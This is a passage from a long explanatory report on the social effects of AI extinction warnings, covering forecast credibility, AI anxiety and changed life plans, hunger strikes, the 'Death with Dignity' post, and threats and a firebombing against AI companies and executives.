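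In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong, and unmet promises like this one hurt the field. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and Britain cut its funding. Simon was promising a benefit, but the case shows that overconfident dates can damage a whole field as well as the person who gave them.

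Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is different. If it is exactly 10%, he expects people to survive the decade nine times out of ten, so their survival would hardly count against him. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is right and that there is no danger at all. If the forecaster gave a probability *p* and the date passes safely, the listener should now believe the forecaster with a probability of

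(1 − *p*) ÷ (2 − *p*)

| Forecast | Belief in the forecaster before | Belief after the date passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 47% |
| 50%, as in Paul Christiano's coin flip | 50% | 33% |
| 70%, as in Marcus Williams's estimate | 50% | 23% |

Forecasters who gave higher figures lose more credibility, as they should. Christiano's and Williams's estimates assume that nobody slows AI development, so the calculation applies to them only if that assumption holds. Few listeners will reason this way, and many will have heard only that AI was going to kill everyone by 2030.

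The year 2000 computer problem is the standard example of a danger that people averted. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would have read "00" as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more checking and repairing them. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the problem had been a hoax.

Engineers could show that the Year 2000 computer bug was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. Some faults also went uncorrected. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date change, and more than 150 of them received the wrong result from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

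It is harder to say how much of the spending was necessary. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had prepared very little had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. The danger was real, but the worst forecasts may have exaggerated it.

With AI, people would find it much harder to tell whether a disaster had been averted or was never coming, because nobody can test what superintelligence would have done. If governments restrict AI and humanity is still alive in 2035, campaigners will credit the restrictions and sceptics will say there was never any danger. Dorothy Martin also said that her group's efforts had prevented the flood, so campaigners who claim to have averted a disaster will need better evidence than the fact that it did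 not happen. They could, for example, point to dangerous behaviour that testers found in a system before its release.

Most of the dates in current AI warnings are still in the future. *AI 2027* gives dates from March 2027 to mid-2030, Christiano's three years end in November 2029, and the decade in Jacob Coxon's warning ends a year later. Researchers therefore can't yet know how people's trust will change when these dates pass. To measure the change, they would have to record now how much people trust the speakers and whether those people remember hearing a probability or a certainty, because by 2030 many will misremember what they were told.

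## Distress, fatalism and changed life plans

People who believe an extinction warning may have to decide within months whether to finish a degree, pay into a pension or have a child, before they know whether the warning was right. Journalists have interviewed people who changed such plans because of AI, and therapists have described patients who are frightened of it. Some of these people fear extinction, some fear losing their jobs, and many fear both.

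### Anxiety about AI

In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, Jo (2026) distinguished five kinds of worry about AI: failing to keep up with the technology, losing one's job or role, being at the mercy of systems nobody can explain, the blurring line between humans and machines, and the survival of humanity. The distinction matters for treatment, because retraining might help someone who fears for her job but not someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

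Jo writes that experts' warnings may strengthen the fear of extinction. Jo does not treat anxiety about AI as a diagnosis, and finds little evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms. In a survey of 217 Romanian adults, stress about AI accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety. The researchers used a general questionnaire about technology. They also questioned people only once, so the link may arise because anxious people find AI more stressful.

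Psychiatrists also lack a good measure of the fear of extinction. The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Jo recommends, covers learning to use AI, job loss, human-like machines and people's dependence on AI, so someone could get a high score without having thought about extinction.

*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* links AI to death more directly, reporting that 96% of 300 participants feared death in the context of rapid AI progress. But its questions were about death in general. For example, 90% agreed with the statement "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety," which people who had never heard of AI could also have agreed with.

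Two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) reported that one in four Americans felt anxious about AI. Thriveworks, which sells therapy, named job security, privacy, climate change and existential dread as possible reasons, so the figure does not measure how many people fear extinction.

Therapists say fears about AI come up more often. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley who now discusses these fears regularly, even with clients outside the technology industry. This does not show that the warnings made more people ill. About a fifth of American adults have an anxiety disorder in any given year, and anxious people often worry about whatever is in the news. A patient who talked about the pandemic in 2020 may talk about AI in 2026 without being any more anxious.

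Some people name extinction as the source of their distress. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, a mother of three who read the September warnings just after taking her children to school and stopped in the street. Kinder had founded an organisation that studies AI's effect on jobs, but she said she reacted to this news "as a mother". *Apocalypse Now?* (Kurtz, 2025) quotes a *New York Times* column in which Yoshua Bengio said he had trouble sleeping because he worried that an AI would design a virus to eliminate humanity. Bengio issues warnings himself, so his case is weak evidence of how hearing them affects people.

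### Savings, degrees and work

The cases in the table come from interviews and public statements. Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and "Henry", a young AI safety researcher who asked for a pseudonym. Price's article appears in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026). Alice Blair spoke to Forbes in 2025.

| Person | Change | Reason given | Extinction named? |
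|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Has not saved for retirement for a decade | AI could kill everyone first | Yes |
| Henry | Gave up dating, donates a third of his income to AI safety groups, planned a shelter at home | About a 50% chance that AI will threaten humanity's survival within a few years | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Has less money each year than the year before | Retirement as people know it will not come | Not explicitly |
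| Alice Blair | Left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then worked for the Center for AI Safety | She might not live to graduate | Yes |
| Jacob Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic | AI companies are gambling with people's lives | Yes |

Soares told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, about his savings, according to TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, presented his decision to stop saving as the result of certainty that everyone will die. But Tech Times' *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reports that Soares had not paid into his 401(k), an American workplace pension, for ten years, so he stopped in about 2016, long before the current warnings.

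Most estimates of the risk would not justify giving up saving for retirement. If the chance of extinction is 10% in each decade, a 35-year-old has a 73% chance of reaching 65 without it happening, and will probably need a pension. If the chance is 70% within three years, as Marcus Williams estimated for a world without regulation, saving looks much less sensible. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also emphasised the likelihood of survival, putting humanity's odds of reaching 2030 at almost 90%. Its headline appears to apply Evan Hubinger's estimate, which covered a decade, to only four years.

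Other people changed their habits because they expected AI to transform the world, for better or worse. One person in Price's article could not imagine leaving money untouched until age 60 because life would be so different by then. Others thought AI would do most intellectual work, so being attractive or funny would matter more than being clever. The writer who republished the article in Chinese adds a story that young AI researchers have taken up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer. A survey of people who had stopped saving would therefore include both those who expect catastrophe and those who expect abundance.

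Students' reasons for leaving college early also differ. In the same Forbes article as Blair, Nikola Jurković, a recent Harvard graduate, gave a reason that does not depend on extinction, saying that if AI was going to automate someone's career by the end of the decade, each year at college took a year off a short career.

Henry and Blair both took up work meant to prevent the disaster, so they were not fatalists. Henry was also preparing in case prevention failed. He thought he could build a shelter against a deadly virus for under $10,000, with filtered air and three years of food. It would help only if AI killed most people but not everyone. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon told the BBC that some of his former colleagues had looked at rural property, but he did not say how many.

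These cases show that some people make considerable sacrifices to act on the belief. They don't show how common this is, because journalists look for people who have done something striking. Most of the people involved already worked on AI or were about to, and a warning might affect people in other jobs quite differently.

### Decisions about children

Parents and would-be parents have for years discussed whether to have children on forums where people take AI risk seriously. In a thread titled *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*, one person argued that the hard work of raising a child comes early and the rewards grow with time, so people should estimate when the rewards will outweigh the work and whether the world will last that long. The same person advised anyone who wanted children to have them soon. Another thought the forecasts made little difference to the decision, because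 even 100 years would be too short for a fulfilling life.

*Raising children on the eve of AI* compares this with the Cold War, when a couple asked their priest whether it was right to have a child despite the risk of nuclear war. The writer, a parent, expects great changes within the children's lifetimes but also remembers the many groups that wrongly expected the world to end, and does not want to be "a crackpot" who fails to prepare them for a fairly normal life. People in these discussions give human survival as a reason for hesitating, but showing that anyone had fewer children because of it would require a survey that followed people for years.

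### The 2025 hunger strikes

In early September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco that lasted about a month. He called on the company to repair the harm it was already causing and to stop racing to build more powerful AI, which he said threatened to destroy life on Earth. A few days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, warning of human extinction. Trazzi wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit publicly to halting development if the other leading companies did the same. He stopped after about a week to protect his health.

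A hunger strike is drastic, but it is the opposite of resignation, because it makes sense only if the company might give way. It also harms nobody except the striker, unlike attacks on AI companies or their staff. In 2022, before he campaigned about AI, Reichstadter climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. He was therefore willing to risk his safety for a cause before fear of extinction gave him a new one.

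### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI, and that people should try to help it die with slightly more dignity. Because of the date, many readers wondered whether he meant it. A comment that he and Soares endorsed explained that the only jokes were the title and the last answer, which pretends that the rest is an April Fool's joke.

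By "dignity" Yudkowsky meant improving humanity's odds of survival, however poor they were. He measured it in log odds, where *p* is the probability of survival:

log odds = log₂(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Every doubling of the odds of survival adds one point, so raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about one point, as is raising it from 33% to 50%. Someone who thinks survival is almost impossible can therefore still make progress that seems worthwhile.

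The measure also discourages desperate gambles. If the chance of survival is 1%, a modest plan might raise it to 2%, while a reckless one might be equally likely to raise it to 8% or cut it to 0.1%. The reckless plan gives a higher average chance of survival, about 4%, but on this measure it loses about 0.1 points on average, while the modest plan gains one point. A reader who cared only about survival could object that the measure ranks the plans wrongly. Yudkowsky, however, distrusted people's judgement in such situations, and warned readers against rash acts and against convincing themselves that an implausible scheme would work.

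The post tells people to keep working without hope, so it is fatalistic in tone but not in its advice. Readers disagreed about whether anyone could follow that advice. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted, for the sake of argument, that humanity was very likely doomed, but called the framing "demotivating and depressing". In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing game, and playing to your outs means concentrating on how to win.

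*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* defends the post as a way to overcome inaction. It argues that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, and either lie in bed depressed or spend their salaries on short-term pleasures. Because few people can change this tendency, and pretending that the odds are good is self-deception, it concludes that the best option is to adopt a goal they can still achieve. The post's defenders and critics both wanted people to keep trying to prevent extinction, but disagreed about which description of the situation would motivate them to do so.

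The effect probably varies from person to person. One commenter wrote that the post had brought them to tears, noted that other readers seemed fine, and asked how to cope. The speaker in Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech for a midwinter gathering, hates the phrase but finds that it clears the mind. Readers who were completely discouraged by the post may have left the forum without commenting, so the replies probably make its readers look more resilient than they were.

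### Beliefs about the end of the world

About a third of Americans expect the world to end within their lifetime, according to a January 2026 preprint by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. The researchers ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed another 1,409 about how they imagined the end. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* lists the five beliefs the researchers measured, which show how an extinction warning differs from a religious prophecy.

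| Belief | Typical extinction warning | Typical prophecy of Christ's return |
|---|---|---|
| How soon the end will come | Years or decades | Often soon |
| Whether humans will cause it | Yes | Partly or not at all |
| Whether a supernatural force will cause it | No | Yes |
| How much personal control people have | Very little | Some, over their own salvation |
| Whether it will be good or bad | Bad | Good for the saved |

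Billet and colleagues found that these beliefs predicted how people perceived and responded to global risks. The cause and timing people expect for the end of the world might matter. In an earlier study, published in 2013, David Barker and David Bearce reported that Americans who believed in the Second Coming were less likely to support government action on global warming. They argued that people who expect history to end soon have less reason to make sacrifices now for later benefits.

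By that reasoning, someone who expects AI to kill everyone should care less about pensions and sea levels. But a pause in AI development might prevent extinction, so the sooner that person expected extinction, the more they would value a pause, provided they thought people could still prevent it. This fits Rethink Priorities' finding that people who thought extinction by AI more likely were also more likely to support a pause.

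Beliefs about control may also affect how upsetting a warning is. Billet said in LatestLY's *American apocalypse* that people who think their own actions matter in the apocalypse, and who expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. Most extinction warnings offer neither a sense of control nor a utopia, so they may be harder to tolerate than a prophecy. PsyPost also describes experiments in which people who believed strongly in an immortal soul were less inclined to accept an article about the end of the world if researchers had first made them think about other ways of living on. One of these experiments had only 80 participants.

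Nonreligious people in Billet's survey were less likely than others to think the end was near or that God would cause it, but about as likely to think humans could cause it. In most groups, younger people held stronger apocalyptic beliefs than older people. This may help explain why young Americans are more concerned about AI ending humanity, since some may have expected a catastrophe before they heard of superintelligence. The survey cannot show whether apocalyptic beliefs change people's behaviour or whether some other trait explains both the beliefs and the behaviour.

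### Evidence from climate anxiety

Psychologists have studied distress about climate change in far more people than distress about AI. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. More than half agreed that humanity was doomed, and 39% were hesitant to have children, though the survey does not show how many will remain childless.

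People who are distressed about a threat are sometimes more likely to act on it. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 12,000 people in 32 countries about climate change. In 31 of the countries, people with more negative feelings about it had worse mental wellbeing, but in only 12 were they more likely to take part in environmental activism.

A study of 394 Italians by Matteo Innocenti and colleagues (2023) suggests how climate anxiety could lead to both action and paralysis. Among people equally confident in their own abilities, those with more climate anxiety did more for the environment. But anxious people tended to be less confident, and less confident people did less. This resembles Kim Witte's account of fear and efficacy, though the researchers measured everything at once, so they cannot show which came first.

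Taking part in a campaign might also make distress easier to bear. In a study of 284 American students, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) found that climate anxiety was linked to symptoms of depression mainly among those who took little part in collective action. Joining a group may have protected the others, or depressed students may have lacked the energy to join. If joining does protect people, campaigners who frighten people about AI have a reason to invite them to meetings as well as asking them to sign petitions.

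### Whether the distress is out of proportion

A person who is already depressed may find a prediction of extinction more convincing, or may use it to explain a hopelessness that began earlier. Interviews after a warning cannot rule this out, because people often misremember how they felt before. Researchers would need to measure the same people's sleep, mood and beliefs before and after a warning. The research institute ORI's project *The End of the World*, which began in 2025, describes the literature on public views of human extinction as "scanty".

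People who take the warnings seriously can reasonably object when others treat their fear as a symptom. A doctor who told a patient that she had a 10% chance of dying within ten years would expect her to be upset, and would not call it a disorder. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate believes that they and everyone they love face a similar risk, so calm might need more explanation than distress.

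Jo asks clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is excessive compared with the actual threat. They cannot do this reliably for extinction by AI, because experts' estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty. Even a reasonable fear can disrupt sleep, work and friendships, lead to thoughts of suicide, and leave a patient unable to consider evidence against their belief. Clinicians can check for these harms more easily than they can judge whether the fear is excessive.

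The choice of treatment raises the same difficulty. Thriveworks suggests challenging negative thoughts, which helps most when the thoughts are mistaken. Jo also lists therapies based on acceptance and on finding meaning, which do not require the therapist to decide who is right about superintelligence. With these therapies, a patient who still believes the chance of extinction is 10% can learn not to lie awake over it.

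## Threats and violence against AI companies and their staff

On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate alight and injured nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction". He has pleaded not guilty, and the prosecution's account has not been proven. People who say that extinction warnings lead to violence often cite this attack, but some of the other known threats against AI companies had nothing to do with extinction.

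### The firebomb case

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, gives the fullest public description of the document. In the first of its three parts, headed "Your Last Warning", Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, listed other AI executives and investors, and said that he "must lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. The second part was about the danger of AI, and its title contained the phrase about extinction. The third was a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine" to redeem himself.

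Villalobos does not name any book, speaker or group that influenced Moreno-Gama, or explain how killing executives was meant to save humanity. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) cites a report saying that Moreno-Gama had recently written about AI leading to human extinction, so he probably did not invent the motive after the attack. Fortune (2026) called him an "AI doomer" in its headline.

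Moreno-Gama may also have had a model for violence that did not come from warnings about AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that, in online messages, he had called for "Luigi-ing" technology executives. The term refers to Luigi Mangione, whom police arrested for the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024.

*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) lists two federal charges against Moreno-Gama. Attempted destruction of property by means of explosives carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs, carries up to 10. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

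California prosecutors brought eight more charges against Moreno-Gama, including two of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). Later that month a judge refused to release him, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. The judge said he had to protect the public, though he accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill. The prosecutor argued that Moreno-Gama had planned the attack for weeks and that only luck had prevented deaths.

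His public defender, Diamond Ward, told the court that he had no criminal record and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that she also said he had a history of autism and accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into attempted murder. Prosecutors complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, so outsiders cannot yet judge the medical evidence.

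In July, Ward said her client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of ordinary prosecution), but that the defence was not seeking it at that time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial.

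Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if investigators found an accomplice, psychosis alone would be a less complete explanation for the attack.

### Other threats and incidents

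The earliest known case is also one of the most closely connected to the argument about extinction. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a threat. *WIRED* reported that the man suspected of making it had belonged to Stop AI, a group that uses nonviolent protest, including blockades, to oppose the development of superintelligence. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member in a dispute over money and had renounced nonviolence. The group had warned the police and the companies because it feared he might get a weapon, but no attack followed.

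Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people who had allegedly fired from a car near Altman's home. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026), presented the shooting as a second attack, although police had given no motive. Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, reported that it was unclear whether anyone had deliberately targeted the house. According to Gizchina, the two were charged with negligent discharge of a gun, and OpenAI said there was no indication that the home was a target. Without further evidence, the shooting can't be counted as an effect of extinction warnings.

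Anthropic has also received threats. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who got into the company's lobby on 15 April with an envelope that had an executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. He may have been making a threat, passing on a real one or imagining one. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest.

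In the same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to torture employees' children. His stated motive was a personal grievance, as he called this punishment for a theft he accused the company of committing. A South Korean man threatened to blow up the company's headquarters while talking to its chatbot, Claude. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he was apparently joking after becoming frustrated with the chatbot's answers.

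Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, reported that threats against AI executives had risen sevenfold in 2026. A sevenfold rise could mean an increase from three threats to 21 or from 300 to 2,100. The total also depends on how hard companies look, and threats typed to a chatbot would rarely have been counted a few years ago. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counted at least nine police reports by Anthropic in 2026. Five concerned messages to Claude, and the company reported some users even though its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible.

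### From extinction to violence, premise by premise

Someone who believes an extinction warning still needs several more beliefs to conclude that they should attack an AI company.

| Premise | Whether extinction warnings assert it |
|---|---|
| AI will kill everyone unless someone stops it | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares assert this about superintelligence built with current methods. Most others give a probability or none |
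| Particular people are causing the danger | Often. Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic by name |
| Lawful means will fail | Rarely. Most warnings call for laws, treaties or a pause |
| An attack would reduce the danger | None of the well-known warnings asserts this |
| Killing is justified if it saves more lives | Not for individuals. Yudkowsky accepts it for governments in one situation |

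The warnings therefore supply much of the first two premises and little of the rest. But someone who follows the news closely could arrive at the third premise, that persuasion has failed, without reading a prediction that it would. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, Dario Amodei agreed with much of Coxon's warning but rejected a halt, and the hunger strikes of 2025 did not stop either company.

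The size of the predicted disaster can make almost any act look worthwhile. With eight billion lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. But an attack could also raise the risk by the same amount, perhaps by discrediting the campaign for a treaty. An attacker has no way to measure such a small change in risk, so they can't know whether the attack is justified even on these terms. If it succeeds, however, it is certain to harm its victims.

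There are good reasons to expect violence to have a negative effect. Several companies in at least two countries are racing to build more capable AI, and none depends on one person. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, and nothing suggests that the company would have stopped developing AI if he had stayed away. Warnings that blame a race between companies also weaken the case for attacking anyone in it, because a rival would continue the work.

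Research on political violence and protest also suggests that attacks are unlikely to help the attackers' cause. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US government had designated as terrorist and found that they achieved only 7% of their 42 policy goals. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found in experiments that extreme protest tactics made people less supportive of the protesters' movement. Neither study concerned lone attackers or AI, and assassinations have occasionally changed policy. But a campaign for an international treaty needs public support more than most causes do.

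Opponents of abortion have long faced a version of this argument. Many believe that abortion kills millions of innocent people, and they can name the doctors who perform it. In 1994 Paul Hill killed a doctor and his escort outside a Florida clinic and claimed he was defending unborn children. The judge did not allow this as a legal defence, and leading anti-abortion organisations condemned him. The National Abortion Federation has counted 11 murders connected with attacks on abortion providers in the United States since 1977. Tens of millions of people have accepted those two premises without killing anyone, but the few who did kill caused lasting fear among clinic staff.

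### The airstrike sentence

Critics who accuse AI campaigners of encouraging violence often quote Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*. He wrote that governments enforcing a worldwide ban on large training runs should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was not asking readers to attack anything, and he has rejected violence by individuals, partly because it would not stop AI development.

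It is a little too generous to defend his proposal as treaty enforcement, because the data centre in his example is in a country that has not agreed to the ban. He also wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. A reader can understand this position correctly and still find it reckless. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a future danger, the United Nations Security Council condemned the attack.

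Even so, a government can publish a rule in advance, check whether a country is breaking it, negotiate and offer a way to comply, while someone who decides alone that an executive should die does none of this. Supporting armed police does not mean supporting vigilantes. But the sentence does present preventing superintelligence as something that can be worth killing for, and a reader who has given up on governments might keep that idea and drop the condition. It is not known whether anyone has done so.

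### Apocalyptic belief and political violence

Expecting the end of the world rarely makes people violent. In a survey by Matthew Billet and colleagues, about a third of Americans expected the world to end within their lifetime, which would be roughly 90 million adults. Almost all of them live peacefully. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because many of them expect God to bring about the end and so have no reason to attack anyone to prevent it.

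In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), the religious studies scholar Catherine Wessinger distinguished three kinds of millennialist groups involved in violence: groups that outsiders had attacked, groups whose ideology called for overthrowing the existing order, and "fragile" groups that turned to violence when they feared they would not reach their ultimate goal. She counted Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, among the fragile groups. Its leader had predicted Armageddon for years, but his predictions were failing and the police were closing in.

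Most people who hear an AI warning do not belong to a closed group with a leader they revere, so researchers can learn little about the general public from these cases. The idea of fragility may be more useful for understanding committed campaigners. Someone who has given up a career to stop superintelligence, and then sees the companies moving faster, also has a goal that is getting harder to reach. Stop AI's account of its former member is compatible with this, though the dispute over money suggests he had other troubles.

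Nicole Tausch and colleagues (2011) tested the role of hopelessness in *Explaining Radical Group Behavior*. They surveyed German students who opposed tuition fees, as well as Muslims in India and Britain. People who thought political action could succeed were more willing to join lawful protests and less likely to support violence. Contempt for opponents was associated with more support for violence, and anger mainly with lawful protest. The study relied on questionnaires, and presumably few respondents went on to commit violence.

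If the same is true of AI, a warning would be more likely to lead to violence if it convinces people that politics is useless or that AI executives are contemptible than if it only frightens them. Offering a persuasive lawful remedy would both encourage people to act and make violence less likely. These are hypotheses, since nobody has tested them with AI warnings.

Language can also affect a minority of an audience without changing the average attitude. The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe (2014) gave Americans political messages with or without mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities but had little effect on everyone else.

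The nearest precedent for violence against AI researchers may be an attack over nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-replicating machines could escape control and destroy life on Earth, a scenario known as "grey goo", though he later judged such an accident unlikely. In 2011 a Mexican group sent a bomb that injured two academics, and mentioned self-replicating nanomachines in its explanation (described by Leigh Phillips in *Nature*, 2012). But the group opposed modern technology in general and admired Ted Kaczynski, the American whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995. Drexler's warning may have influenced the group's choice of victims, but the group might have attacked other scientists without it.

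### Whether warnings caused the attacks

Suppose extinction warnings reach 100 million people and five of them each attack an AI company. The risk that any one listener becomes an attacker is one in 20 million, so it would be absurd to treat an ordinary person who worries about extinction as dangerous. But the warnings could still have caused anywhere from none to all five of the attacks, depending on how many would have happened without them.

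| Attacks by the same 100 million people without the warnings | Extra attacks due to the warnings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 |

Suppose 100 million people heard the warnings and five of them attacked an AI company. Nobody can observe how many of them would have attacked without the warnings. The best substitute would be another 100 million people, alike in every other way, who had not heard the warnings. If only one person in that group attacked, the warnings would appear to multiply the risk by five. But if both groups were equally likely to attack, six attacks would still split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. With so few cases, researchers could not confidently tell a fivefold increase from chance.

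Threats are much more common than attacks, so they allow better tests. Researchers could compare the weeks before and after a warning that spreads very suddenly, as Coxon's did in September 2026. They would also need to track threats against technology executives whose work is unrelated to the warning. In a hypothetical example, monthly threats rise from 10 to 25 against AI executives after a warning, and from 20 to 30 against other technology executives. A 50% increase, like that for the other executives, would have brought threats against AI executives to 15, so the remaining ten could be attributed to the warning.

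The result would still be reliable only if nothing else had happened to AI companies in those weeks. Reports of escaped AI systems, anger about data centres and fear of unemployment could all make people threaten AI executives but not other executives. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted after the firebombing that most Americans' pessimism about AI came from more immediate concerns, such as automation at work. Researchers would therefore have to count the threats and record which ones mention extinction.

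A second approach would be to compare people who have threatened AI companies with people of the same age and background who are equally opposed to AI but have threatened nobody. If both groups had read the same warnings, the warnings would not explain why only one group made threats. Investigators could also look at the order of events in a single case. The warnings would be a poor explanation if a man had wanted to kill an executive before he took any interest in AI. They would be more plausible if he had been peaceful until he became convinced that everyone would die, though this would not prove that the warnings caused his actions.

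The public evidence does not establish that order for Moreno-Gama. The firebombing happened five months before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's thread cannot have contributed to it, but earlier warnings may have. A finding of psychosis would not rule out the influence of those warnings. Brooke Cannon and Lorraine Kramer (2012) studied a century of records from an American psychiatric hospital and found that patients' delusions reflected the events and technology of their time, so someone who becomes psychotic in 2026 may fear AI because people are talking about it.

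A warning might change whom a person attacks without making an attack more likely. The total amount of violence would then stay the same, but AI executives would face more of it. Paul Gill and Emily Corner found that about a third of 119 terrorists who acted alone had a history of mental illness, a far higher share than among terrorists in groups. Most people with a mental illness never attack anyone, so illness, like ideology, is not a complete explanation.

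### What speakers owe their audience

An engineer who believes a dam is about to burst should say so, even if someone might respond by attacking the company that built it. Silence would leave people downstream unprotected in order to prevent a much less likely harm. A researcher who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone has the same reason to speak. The attacker is to blame for an attack. People who disagree with the researcher's forecast can say so without accusing the researcher of incitement.

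In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government may punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to do so. A prediction of extinction combined with a call for a treaty falls well short of that standard. But speakers can be careless without breaking the law. They could warn about extinction without calling AI executives murderers or publishing where they live, since neither would help anyone avoid the danger.

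Since the lockdown at OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home, anyone who gives a public warning can foresee that a few listeners might consider violence. Speakers can explicitly reject violence, as PauseAI and Stop AI do by committing to nonviolence. Stop AI went further and reported a former member, which makes it hard to accuse the group of secretly welcoming attacks.

A speaker's rejection of violence is more useful when it comes with reasons. "We condemn violence" can sound like a formality to someone who thinks the speaker's premises justify it. The speaker could add that an attack would not stop development, that it would turn the public against regulation, and that killing people is wrong even when the killer expects to save others. The first two reasons address listeners who are weighing consequences, and the third holds whatever they conclude. These reasons will not reach everyone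 who is in a psychotic episode.

Discouraging violence is harder for speakers who doubt that politics will succeed. They cannot honestly promise that lawful means will work, and research by Tausch and colleagues suggests that hopelessness is linked to support for violence. They can still say that lawful means have a better chance than violence. Yudkowsky took roughly this position in his "Death with Dignity" post, where he expected humanity to lose but warned readers against desperate acts.

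Executives who issue warnings have the same responsibilities as others who do. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he helped spread the idea that his alleged attacker wrote about. It would be unreasonable to say that he invited the attack by signing it. Critics who blame other signatories or campaigners for the attack should hold them to the same standard.

### How companies and critics responded

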